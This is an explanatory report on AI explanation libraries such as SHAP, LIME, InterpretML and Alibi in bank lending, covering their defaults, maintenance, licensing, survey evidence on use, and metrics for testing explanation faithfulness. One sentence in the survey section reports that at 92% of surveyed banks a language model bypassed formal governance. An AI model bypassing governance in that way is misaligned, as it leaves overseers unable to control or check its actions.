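| SHAP | University of Washington and Microsoft Research; now community contributors | Shapley-based attribution | Any, with faster versions for trees, linear models and neural networks | MIT | 0.54.1, October 2026 | Active |
| LIME | Marco Tulio Ribeiro | Local linear approximation | Any classifier that returns probabilities | BSD | 0.2.0.1, June 2020 | No release in six years |
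| InterpretML | Microsoft Research | EBMs, other interpretable models and post-hoc methods | Trains its own and explains black boxes | MIT | 0.7.8, March 2026 (as of May 2026) | Active |
| Alibi | Seldon, whose business TrueFoundry bought in 2026 | Anchors, counterfactuals, SHAP, integrated gradients and others | Depends on the method | Business Source License 1.1 | 0.9.6, April 2024 | No release in over two years |

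SHAP and InterpretML are listed under the MIT licence (SHAP, 2026; CRAN, *Package {interpret}*, 2026), and LIME is listed on PyPI under a BSD licence. Both licences allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially. They also disclaim any warranty, so no one is obliged to fix errors for a bank that uses the code.

A library can keep working without new releases. LIME's method is simple and settled, and the library needs very little from the model it explains. But a bank that finds a fault in LIME will probably have to fix it itself.

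### From a trained model to a reason

Suppose the lender wants to explain why it refused the applicant with missed payments and high debt. Its program gives SHAP the trained model and, as background data, the ten people from the earlier example. SHAP selects an algorithm. The program then passes in the applicant's record, and SHAP returns an object containing the applicant's features, the starting risk of 0.106, and the values for missed payments (0.174) and high debt (0.120).

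The software can check that these numbers add up to the prediction of 0.400. SHAP's *Release notes* date this check for tree models and neural networks to November 2019. The check catches some calculation errors but not a badly chosen background, because the values add up correctly whichever background is used.

One more command draws a waterfall chart, which starts at 0.106 and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches 0.400. Red bars raise the model's output and blue bars lower it. Both of the applicant's bars are red, so both features raise the predicted risk of default. In a model that scores creditworthiness, red bars would count in the applicant's favor, so staff who use both kinds of model could easily misread a chart.

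The lender also has to store enough to repeat the calculation later. SHAP's result holds the values but not the background cases or the model version, so the lender must record these separately. Alibi returns an object that holds both the explanation and the method's settings, but the lender would still need to keep the model, the data and a list of the software versions it used.

Both libraries leave the lender to write the explanation that the applicant reads. The lender's code typically ranks the features that raised the risk, keeps the top few and looks up an approved wording for each. This step can change the main reason given. Suppose the model had three separate features for missed payments, on credit cards, loans and phone bills, each with a value of 0.058. High debt, at 0.120, would come first unless the lender added the three together to get 0.174. The lender has to decide which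 features to group, and a validator who checks only the SHAP values would miss the effect of that decision.

### Choices the defaults make

The pipeline above began with a deliberate choice of background data, but users can skip that step. In the first example on SHAP's project page, the user supplies only a tree model. TreeSHAP then uses the branch counts stored in the model, so the training cases become the comparison group, even if nobody at the lender has considered whether they suit a refusal letter. If the lender does supply background data, TreeSHAP breaks correlations between features by default.

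To save time, SHAP may use only a sample of the background it is given. Versions before 0.52.0, released in May 2026, didn't log a message when this happened. Newer versions do, but at the "INFO" level, which Python hides by default. If the software drew five of the ten people at random, one sample in twelve would contain nobody with high debt alone, and high debt would then overtake missed payments as the main reason. Real samples are larger and seldom so unrepresentative, but the lender should at least know that sampling occurred.

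Since August 2020, SHAP has also had a general command that chooses an algorithm based on the model and the background data. The algorithms differ in speed, and unlike TreeSHAP, the two for neural networks are approximations that rest on different assumptions. Two teams could therefore run the same command on different models and get values of different quality.

For many boosted-tree classifiers, SHAP by default explains the raw output, which is in log-odds, rather than the probability. Recalculating the ten-person example in log-odds gives 1.14 for missed payments and 0.95 for high debt. The order is the same, but the share of the increase due to missed payments falls from 59% to 55%. If a lender reported such shares to customers, the figures would depend partly on the scale used.

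The choice of chart also affects what users can see. SHAP's standard bar chart for a whole dataset shows the average size of each feature's SHAP values, but not whether they are positive or negative. A feature that raises predicted risk for half the borrowers and lowers it for the other half can look the same as one that raises it for everybody. The beeswarm chart, which plots a dot for each borrower, shows the difference but is harder for newcomers to read.

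Defaults can also change between versions. InterpretML's *Releases* record that the library began smoothing its EBMs' curves by default in February 2024 and raised the default limit on training rounds from 5,000 to 25,000 in March. The changes were meant to improve the models, but an EBM's curves are its explanation, so a lender that retrained on the same data with the same code after an update could get different explanations.

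A change of format is potentially more dangerous. Before March 2024, for models with several outputs, such as "repays" and "defaults", SHAP returned a list with one entry per output. Version 0.45.0 replaced the list with a single array indexed first by applicant. Code that used to fetch the second output could now fetch the second applicant's results. InterpretML adapted to the new format eight days later. The KernelSHAP example on SHAP's project page still appears to use the old indexing order.

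### When a library is abandoned

Alibi began as open-source software, and *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) describes it that way. On 22 January 2024 Seldon moved it from the permissive Apache 2.0 licence to the Business Source License, under which anyone can read the code but most organisations have to pay to use it in production. Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* list a limited exception for non-profit educational institutions. In its announcement, Seldon (2024) said it made the change to fund further improvements, control how others commercialised the code and reduce "the threat of others benefitting from our efforts".

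Only two full releases followed, one on the day of the change and the other in April 2024. But Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, still recorded activity in Alibi's code repository in September 2025, when it had 155 open issues. Seldon's sister library for detecting unusual data, Alibi Detect, had a release in December 2025, according to pepy.tech's *alibi-detect* page.

In 2026 TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, acquired Seldon's "business and customers" (Bajaj, 2026, *TrueFoundry + Seldon*). Bajaj promised those customers continued support while they adopted TrueFoundry's platform. The announcement does not mention Alibi, so the toolkit's future is unclear.

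A bank that already uses Alibi can keep version 0.9.4, from July 2023, which is free under the old licence but receives no corrections. It can also seek a commercial licence for 0.9.6 or wait for that version to become free. Under the licence for another product, Seldon Core 1, each version becomes Apache-licensed four years after its release. If Alibi's licence has the same term, version 0.9.6 will become free for production use in April 2028, when it will be four years old.

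The SHAP project published nothing between June 2022 and July 2023. Its permissive licence let users copy the code into a community version and repair it there without asking permission, and the main project later merged their work. Banks could also have copied and repaired the code. After the project resumed, it still needed more maintainers and appealed for them in its notes for March 2024. SHAP's notes for May 2026 credit an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and two other contributors with rewriting the connections between the library's Python and its faster compiled code.

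A bank needs its explanation library to be maintained even if it never wants a new feature, because the software around the library keeps changing. In March 2025, SHAP's maintainers fixed a bug that produced wrong values for tree models with missing data when SHAP was used with newer versions of scikit-learn, a widely used library for training models. A bank that updated scikit-learn but not SHAP could have had correct predictions with wrong explanations.

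Freezing every version avoids such surprises for a while and lets a bank reproduce the explanation it gave for an old decision, but it also blocks other updates. SHAP 0.50.0, released in November 2025, dropped support for Python 3.9 and 3.10, so a bank still using either had to upgrade Python or go without later corrections. SHAP has since become less dependent on other projects' release schedules. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists a September 2026 test version that no longer requires Numba and llvmlite, two libraries whose versions SHAP had previously restricted.

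A bank can keep a copy of an open-source library and its dependencies, and run it for as long as it has a compatible computer. If the bank uses a cloud service instead, it may be unable to repeat an old explanation after the provider changes or withdraws the service, even if it has kept the model, the applicant's record and the background data.

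## How widely the tools are used, and for what

Download counts reflect only installation, and a bank can install an explanation library without running it. Surveys show that many financial firms do run explanation methods on at least some of their models. There is much less evidence about what they do with the results, and a firm can run these methods without acting on the output.

### Downloads

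ClickHouse, a database company, publishes download counts for PyPI packages. In 2025, its *shap* page showed 7.5 million downloads in a month and 301 million in total, which put SHAP in the top 1% of Python packages.

SHAP certainly has far fewer users than downloads. Programmers often test their code on a fresh virtual machine, which installs every library again. A team that runs 20 such tests each working day could account for about 400 downloads a month. Some people also download SHAP only because another package they install, such as the Shapash dashboard, needs it.

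Download counts also miss some use. A bank may download a library once, approve it and distribute it to hundreds of staff from its own server. A bank that gets SHAP values from a cloud service may never download the library. These omissions are probably small compared with the repeated automatic downloads, but nobody can convert the total into a number of users, let alone a number of banks.

### UK firms in 2024

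The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI several times since 2019. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports replies from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those used some explainability method. The most common methods were feature importance (72%), which here means a general ranking of a model's features, and SHAP (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

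If all these percentages apply to the firms using AI, about 72 firms used some explainability method and about 57, just under half of all respondents, used SHAP. SHAP suits these firms' models, since gradient boosting, the technique behind boosted-tree models, accounted for 32% of reported AI uses. Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, came second with 10%.

The percentages are shares of firms, not of models. The median firm had nine uses of AI, but the median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international ones. A bank that ran SHAP on one fraud model would count the same as one that explained all 39 of its systems.

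Firms use many of these systems for work other than lending. The most common purpose was improving internal processes, reported by 41% of respondents, followed by cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality, meaning impact on the business and its customers, and 16% as high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. An explanation in one of these firms may therefore go to an analyst deciding whether to investigate a suspicious payment, and customers may never see it.

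Most firms that used an explanation method did not claim to understand their AI completely. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 34% said they had a complete understanding of the technologies they used, and 46% said they had only a partial one. The 34% amounts to about 34 firms. Even if all of them used explanation methods, they would make up less than half of the roughly 72 firms that did. The Bank of England attributes the lack of understanding largely to models bought from other companies.

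### Bought-in systems in 2026

The two regulators published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full set of questions. The share using AI was 86%, up from 75% in 2024, but the regulators warned against comparing the years directly because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed.

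Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about the ones they build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their internally developed systems. For third-party systems, 24% claimed deep knowledge and 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some firms apparently have both deep knowledge and a vendor's assurance.

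These are firms' descriptions of themselves, and deep knowledge of a model differs from having an explanation of its predictions. A lender can know its own scorecard thoroughly without any toolkit. It can also run KernelSHAP on a credit model that it rents and learn which features moved a prediction, but not what data the vendor used for training or whether the vendor had tested the model on similar borrowers. To use the faster TreeSHAP, the lender would need the model itself from the vendor.

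The gap in knowledge matters more as firms buy more of their important systems. Third-party products rose from 33% of all reported AI systems in 2024 to 39% in 2026, and from 35% to 53% of high-materiality systems. High-materiality systems fell from 16% to about 7% of the total over the same period, although their number grew. Wraight adds that ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems, so percentages of systems mostly describe large users of AI, while percentages of firms count a small insurer the same as a big bank.

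The mix of technology has changed too, so the 2024 figures for SHAP may not reflect current practice. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that can power chatbots, made up 17% of reported AI uses in 2024. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. The categories don't match exactly, but the shift is large. SHAP became popular for explaining models that score rows in a table, and a bank may still run it on every credit model but have nothing similar for most of the systems it has added since.

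### Surveys beyond the UK

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. As in the UK, the financial firms use AI mostly for internal work. Of these firms, 79% had at least piloted AI for process automation, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk.

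In this survey, 56% of regulators named opaque models and a lack of explainability as a top risk. More of them named data privacy (80%), unreliable outputs (70%), operational and cyber resilience (59%) and AI-related cyberattacks (57%). Financial firms also ranked data privacy and unreliable outputs highest, and 55% of them named the loss of human oversight.

Regulators, financial firms and vendors disagree about who should answer for an AI system. The most common view among regulators, held by 38%, was that the financial institution is mainly responsible. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed, and a larger share of each preferred to decide case by case. A bank could have difficulty if its regulator expects it to account for a model and its vendor does not accept a duty to help.

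FT Longitude, a research business owned by the Financial Times group, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries with SAS and Microsoft. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% would be willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative. 18% had fully operational governance for AI, and 26% of the banks had no dedicated policy on the risks of AI models. At 92% of the banks, at least one language model had bypassed the formal governance framework during development or in operation.

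SAS sells risk and compliance software to banks, and Microsoft sells AI services and tools for overseeing them, so both companies benefit if banks believe their own governance is inadequate. The numbers may still be right, but this is a reason to seek independent confirmation. The 63% figure also comes from a hypothetical question that assumes a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank may not face that choice, since explainable boosting machines often lost little or no accuracy in the comparisons by Nori and colleagues. The responses suggest that many executives would give up some explainability for a high enough return, but they don't show how many have done so.

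Results like these depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded. In the FT Longitude survey, 299 of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, while barely half of the firms in the Cambridge survey had piloted AI for modelling credit risk. Both results could be accurate, because the Cambridge sample includes many companies that may not lend and the FT Longitude question covers a wider range of activities, but neither is a reliable estimate for banks worldwide.

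### From running a tool to acting on it

Suppose a developer at the mortgage lender runs SHAP, finds that the model relies on applicants' record numbers, and retrains it without them. Another lender might generate a SHAP chart for every refusal, store it in case a supervisor asks, and never look at it again. Both lenders would report in a survey that they use SHAP, though only the first changed its model because of an explanation.

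Interviews can tell such cases apart better than surveys can. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, which drew on interviews from 2019, mainly found developers checking models before release. This is real use, and it probably suits the tools, because a developer can test a suspicion by changing the model and can ignore an explanation that doesn't help. But the interviews are seven years old and predate the spread of generative AI, so they are better evidence of how companies began using the tools than of how they use them today.

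More recent evidence is indirect. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms completing the full UK survey in 2026 had a company-wide policy, set of principles or standard for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Firms without monitoring or reviews have fewer occasions to read an explanation and act on it. In the FT Longitude survey, only 19% of banks monitored in real time for drift, a change over time in a model's data or performance.

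Firms still expect people to make most important decisions. In the full UK survey, 80% of firms used AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks in several steps) to support human decisions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the following year, for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers. A member of staff could therefore usually read an explanation before acting, but these figures don't show whether an explanation is available or whether it ever changes the person's mind.

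A bank could measure the effect of explanations by recording how many models its validators sent back because of one, how many releases were delayed as a result, and how many individual decisions staff reversed after reading one. It would also need to check whether those changes were improvements. This may be hard, since 55% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey, and 76% of the large institutions, found it difficult to measure the value of AI.

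### Barriers to adoption

The most concrete obstacle is limited access to other companies' models. In the 2026 UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. Only security and resilience concerns ranked higher, at 40%. Banks are also supposed to govern, validate and monitor the models they buy, which is known as model risk management. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying its principles to vendors' models. Better explanation software would help only a little, since a bank may have no contractual right to inspect the model or to be told when the vendor changes it.

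Generative AI creates further problems. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record a discussion among members from banks, technology companies and other organisations, list three recurring difficulties named at a workshop on explainability, which were the complexity of connected systems, unpredictable outputs and limited transparency from vendors. A credit model normally gives the same application the same score, so one explanation covers every run, but a generative system may answer the same question differently each time, and an explanation of one answer may not fit another. Such systems also often combine several models that their owners can update independently. An explanation of one component may leave out the part that caused an error, or be out of date after the next update.

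One member doubted that complexity alone should make a system high-risk, since financial firms have long experience with complex models, and saw unpredictability as the new difficulty. The workshop defined explainability by outcomes, including whether a system behaves as intended. It recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, and favoured stronger oversight of vendors. Another suggestion was to write separate guidance for companies that develop models and companies that deploy them, which makes sense because most firms know little about the systems they buy. The members spoke for themselves, and the regulators' publication of their proposals does not mean that either regulator has adopted them.

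Similar views came up at meetings with firms earlier in the year, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). Several participants wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. If supervisors agree, banks may put less effort into explaining individual outputs and more into checking results. Participants also complained that different rules in the UK, the US and the EU raised their costs and stopped them from using the same AI system across borders. An explanation process designed for one country may need changes before a bank can use it in another.

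Poor data and a lack of skills are more ordinary barriers that affect all kinds of AI projects. In the Cambridge survey, 49% of traditional financial institutions and 34% of financial technology companies said that poor or unavailable data held back their use of AI. This also makes explanations harder to produce, because a lender with patchy records of past applicants will struggle to assemble suitable background data. Among regulators, 48% cited a lack of training and 47% a shortage of talent as constraints on their own adoption of AI. If the same shortages affect their supervision of banks, some supervisors who receive a bank's SHAP charts may not know to ask which background data the bank used.

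## How explanations are tested against the model

A bank with a SHAP chart for every loan refusal still needs to know whether the charts describe its model correctly. An explanation is harder to check than a prediction. A lender can wait to see whether a borrower defaults, but no later event reveals how much of the predicted risk came from missed payments. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, usually by changing the input or the model and comparing the result with what the explanation implied.

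### Why there is no answer key

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" for real data. The correct explanation depends on what the model has learned, which may include shortcuts that no person would expect. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) write in *BEExAI* that human annotators can't supply it, since they would have to guess at the model's inner workings. Early evaluations often relied on how convincing people found an explanation, which measures plausibility and varies between evaluators.

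Even a tester who knows the model completely has to decide which question an explanation should answer before judging whether it is correct. The two-feature lending model is fully visible, yet SHAP gave missed payments three different values, each correct for a different question.

An explanation can be correct in two senses, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. It can identify the features that really determine the outcome, or the features that influence the model's prediction, even if those features are irrelevant to the outcome. Faithfulness is correctness in the second sense. If a medical model relies on patients' ID numbers, an explanation that names the ID number is faithful, although the number has no bearing on the patient's health.

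### Deleting and restoring features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. The tester replaces the top feature with a reference value, runs the model, replaces the next feature as well, and continues. One common summary is the average fall, or area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σₖ [ s(x) − s(xₖ) ], for k = 0 to L

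Here, s is the model's score for the outcome being explained, x is the case, xₖ is the case without its top k features, and L is the number of removals. A higher result indicates a better explanation. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred case, restores the features, most important first, and measures how quickly the score recovers.

For the refused applicant with missed payments and high debt, s is the predicted risk of default. With the ten-person background, removing missed payments lowers the risk by 0.234, from 0.400 to 0.166. Removing only high debt lowers it by 0.180, and removing both lowers it by 0.294. SHAP ranked missed payments first, so its explanation scores (0 + 0.234 + 0.294) / 3 = 0.176, which is better than the 0.158 for an explanation that ranks high debt first.

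Against approved applicants with neither problem, the result reverses:

| Background | Drop without missed payments | Drop without high debt | Ranking with the better score | SHAP's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 0.234 | 0.180 | Missed payments first | Missed payments first |
| Approved applicants | 0.260 | 0.300 | High debt first | High debt first |

The test result depends on the choice of background data. If a validator reuses the developer's background, SHAP passes in both rows, and the test can't reveal that the background was unsuitable for a refusal letter. If the validator uses a different background, a correctly calculated explanation can fail. Software for these tests often has a default replacement value, such as zero or the feature's average. Sithakoul and colleagues chose zero for their benchmark and said the effect of this choice needed more research.

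Two related tests apply to an explanation that names a set of features R without ranking them:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness is high when the prediction depended on the named features, and sufficiency is low when those features nearly produce the prediction by themselves. With the ten-person background, naming only missed payments gives a comprehensiveness of 0.234 and a sufficiency of 0.180, both better than the scores for naming only high debt. The two tests must rank the features the same way here because, with only two features, keeping one is the same as removing the other.

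The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can conflict when a model uses several features. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment on either a credit card or a loan, and an applicant has missed both. An explanation that lists only the missed card payment passes the sufficiency test, because that alone would lead to a refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test, because the missed loan payment would still lead to a refusal without it.

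Deletion can also create unrealistic inputs, as SHAP does when it fills in absent features. If a tester blanks out a patch of a medical scan, the score may fall because the patch mattered or because the model wasn't trained on images with blank patches.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in 2019, known as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an explanation method to rank the features of every case in the training and test data, then replaces the top t% in each case with an uninformative value. A new model learns from the altered training data, and the tester measures its accuracy A on the altered test data:

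accuracy lost = A(original) − A(retrained without the top t%)

One test blanks out the features that an explanation method ranks as most important, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new model was trained on data with blanks, any loss should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar inputs. The tester then repeats the procedure with features chosen at random. If the method is good, removing the features it ranked highest should reduce accuracy more than random removal does.

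However, the test examines a different model from the one the lender uses. If the lender's model relies on missed card payments, a model retrained without them may predict almost as well from missed loan payments. Accuracy would barely fall, even though the explanation of the original model was right. ROAR also requires a new training run for every explanation method and every percentage of features removed. It measures a method's average performance, so a validator can't use it to check whether one applicant's explanation is faithful.

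### Predicting the size of a change

Deletion tests mostly check the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks the numbers:

infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

To measure infidelity, the tester makes random changes to the input and uses the attributions to predict how much the model's score will fall after each change. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower values are better.

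The result depends on which changes the tester makes. Suppose the tester codes each of the applicant's problems as 1 if present and 0 if absent, then removes one problem at a time. SHAP's values against approved applicants, 0.16 and 0.20, are each 0.10 smaller than the real drops, so its infidelity is 0.01. Feature ablation, a simpler method, reports the drop from removing each feature by itself. Its values, 0.26 and 0.30, equal the real drops, so its infidelity is zero.

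If the tester also removes both problems together, as often as each one separately, SHAP does better than feature ablation. The real drop from removing both is 0.36, which SHAP predicts exactly, while feature ablation predicts 0.56. Infidelity is then about 0.007 for SHAP and 0.013 for feature ablation. Feature ablation did well in the first version because the test repeated the method's own calculation.

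Faithfulness correlation is a looser test. It removes random sets of a fixed number of features and calculates the correlation between the sum of their attributions and the fall in the model's score. An explanation whose values were all half the right size would still have a perfect correlation.

### Stability and random weights

Two applicants with almost identical records should usually get similar reasons. Max-sensitivity measures the worst violation of this near a case x:

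max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖, over all y within a distance r of x

In practice, software samples some nearby cases, explains each one and reports the largest change in the attributions. Average sensitivity is the mean change. Lower is better for both, but a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a program that printed the same chart for every applicant would score a perfect zero. A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a model's predicted risk jumps when a loan exceeds 90% of the house's value, explanations on either side of that threshold should differ.

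Adebayo and colleagues developed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester makes a saliency map for a trained neural network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. The tester can randomise one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and measure how similar the maps are after each step, for instance by correlating their pixel rankings. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. A second version compares the original map with one from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

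Randomisation tests catch saliency maps that look convincing because they trace the image. A map that outlines the lungs in a chest scan could seem medically sensible even if the network had learned nothing about lungs. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, consider such tests more useful for deep learning than for the tabular models common in lending. A boosted-tree model has no layers to randomise, though a lender could still retrain it on shuffled labels.

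### Synthetic data with known answers

Researchers who generate their own data can decide which features carry the answer. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe a prototype platform that uses this approach. Its simplest images combine a shape a with background noise η:

x = αa + (1 − α)η

The number α controls how clearly the shape stands out. In one task, the model has to tell a T-shaped block near the top left from an L-shaped block near the bottom right. Four such tasks, each with three kinds of background, make 12 problems. The platform's design also includes brain scans of healthy adults with artificial lesions added, where the model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

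A researcher submits an explanation method, and the platform runs it on a trained model and compares the result with the true area, meaning the pixels that contain the shape or lesion. It calculates three scores, each with a maximum of 1. If the true area has k pixels, precision is the share of the k pixels given the most importance that fall inside it. The second score is based on earth mover's distance, which measures how far the importance would have to move to cover the true area evenly. The third, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the importance that falls inside the true area. This score doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out part of the shape, which matters because a model may need only part of it.

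Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often struggled to beat random baselines in earlier studies with such data, and that some did worse than simple edge detection. Much of the difficulty came from suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the outcome but help a model remove noise from other features. For example, suppose one phone company often reports missed payments by mistake. Being its customer is unrelated to the risk of default, but a credit model could use customer status to discount some of the reported missed payments.

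EXACT counts importance given to a suppressor as an error. Clark and colleagues worry that users will misread that importance, and they criticise faithfulness metrics for rewarding it. But the credit model does use the phone company, so a faithful explanation should mention it. EXACT and the faithfulness metrics disagree because they define a correct explanation differently. EXACT's penalty is misplaced for a validator checking what the model does, but the concern about misreading is reasonable for an applicant who would conclude that the phone company makes people default.

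Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the conflict by measuring importance on the trained model itself. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures in which a bird's parts determine its class. The importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the model's score. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input. The researchers extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tabular data, tested nine explanation methods, and found significant limitations.

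Their reference answers also depend on choices. Removing one part at a time is feature ablation, which gives 0.26 and 0.30 for the refused applicant and counts the 0.20 interaction twice. In the tabular experiment, the reference importance is the effect of lowering a feature by one of 100 small steps. KernelSHAP, as configured in that experiment, replaces the feature with zero, so part of any mismatch could arise because the two methods change the feature differently.

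### Toolkits that run the tests

Explanation libraries contain few of these tests. Sithakoul and colleagues counted two metrics each in Captum and AIX360, while specialised evaluation toolkits have many more. Quantus has the widest range, and OpenXAI adds public leaderboards. Sithakoul and colleagues built BEExAI to cover regression and more kinds of model. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) offers SHAP, LIME and DiCE through the same commands and has a web page for people who don't write code.

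| Toolkit | Metrics | Useful to a lender for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 37 | The widest choice of tests | Many tests designed for images |
| OpenXAI | 22 | Credit datasets, synthetic data and leaderboards | Only two kinds of model, neither based on trees |
| BEExAI | 9 | Tabular data, including boosted trees and regression | One stability metric; attributions only |
| ExplainBench | Fidelity, sparsity and stability | Attributions and counterfactuals on loan data | No published scores |

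The metric counts for the first three come from Sithakoul and colleagues and are approximate, because some Quantus metrics are variants of one another. Because of the mismatch with tabular data, Pereira and colleagues had to pass each table row to Quantus as if it were an image when they ran one of its deletion tests.

Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, reviewed 17 toolkits containing 86 metrics. They compared them with twelve properties of a good explanation that Nauta and colleagues had proposed:

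- Correctness is faithfulness to the model, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.
- Consistency means that identical models get identical explanations, and continuity means that similar cases get similar ones.
- Contrastivity is how well the explanation distinguishes the outcome from alternatives, and covariate complexity is how complicated the feature interactions in it are.
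- Compactness concerns length, composition concerns format, and confidence concerns information about probability.
- Context is relevance to the user's needs, coherence is agreement with what people already know, and controllability is how far users can interact with the explanation.

Quantus covered six of the twelve properties, more than any other toolkit, and eight toolkits covered only one. No toolkit had a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability, so a lender could run all 86 metrics without learning whether a refusal letter contained anything useful to the applicant. Le and colleagues think user studies would assess some of these properties better than automatic tests.

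*Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2025) reviewed earlier benchmarks and found that all of them concentrated on feature importance. It introduced XAIB, which is organised around the twelve properties and can also evaluate explanations that show similar examples. Counterfactuals have received less attention, but a lender can do a basic check by running its model on the altered application to see whether the decision changes.

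### Whether the tests agree

Often they don't. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A model has four yes-or-no inputs and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Three explanations rank the inputs differently, and each one wins a different test:

| Explanation's top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
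|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The example proves that such conflicts are possible, not that they are common. But they also occur on real data. Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets with three kinds of model. They grouped the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of predictive performance that runs from 0 to 1. These are the averages for F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.75, on cases that all three models predicted correctly:

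| Test | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

The metrics in the first two rows both measure faithfulness by removing features, but the three methods score very differently on the faithfulness estimate and almost the same on selectivity. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation scores so well on the faithfulness estimate because both alter the input in similar ways, as in the infidelity calculation above. Selectivity may therefore be the fairer comparison, but it gives a lender little reason to prefer any of the three methods. KernelSHAP beats LIME on the faithfulness estimate but is much less stable, which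 may be partly because the researchers used only 200 samples per explanation.

Better-performing models did not reliably get better explanations. Pereira and colleagues attribute more of the variation to the complexity of the datasets. Some scores were also far above the average. In one group of models with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.85, max-sensitivity for feature ablation averaged 12.8 but reached 72.6. Each dataset contributed only about five cases per class, so these figures are better evidence that extreme scores occur than of how often they occur.

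The larger BEExAI benchmark, with about 50 datasets, had a clearer winner on some tests. For neural networks, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling came first on more than 59% of datasets for each of four faithfulness metrics. But on infidelity, also a faithfulness metric, plain gradients came first most often, on 45% of datasets. On diamond-price data, gradients had the best infidelity (0.098) and the worst faithfulness correlation (0.302, against 0.884 for the Shapley method). Infidelity scores on this data ranged only from 0.098 to 0.107 across all six methods, so ranking first meant very little.

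Another review, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other. It recommends reporting several metrics and where they disagree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 400 metrics. They also cite four studies that tested the metrics themselves and judged many unreliable.

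The same metric can give very different values in different software. Le and colleagues calculated infidelity for one image of a handwritten digit. For integrated gradients, the original code gave 1.21, InterpretDL 2.36, Captum 5,735 and Quantus 24,780, largely because each changed the image differently by default. All four ranked three explanation methods in the same order, which is reassuring but comes from one image. A bank that sets a maximum acceptable infidelity in its validation policy would also need to specify the software, its version and its settings.

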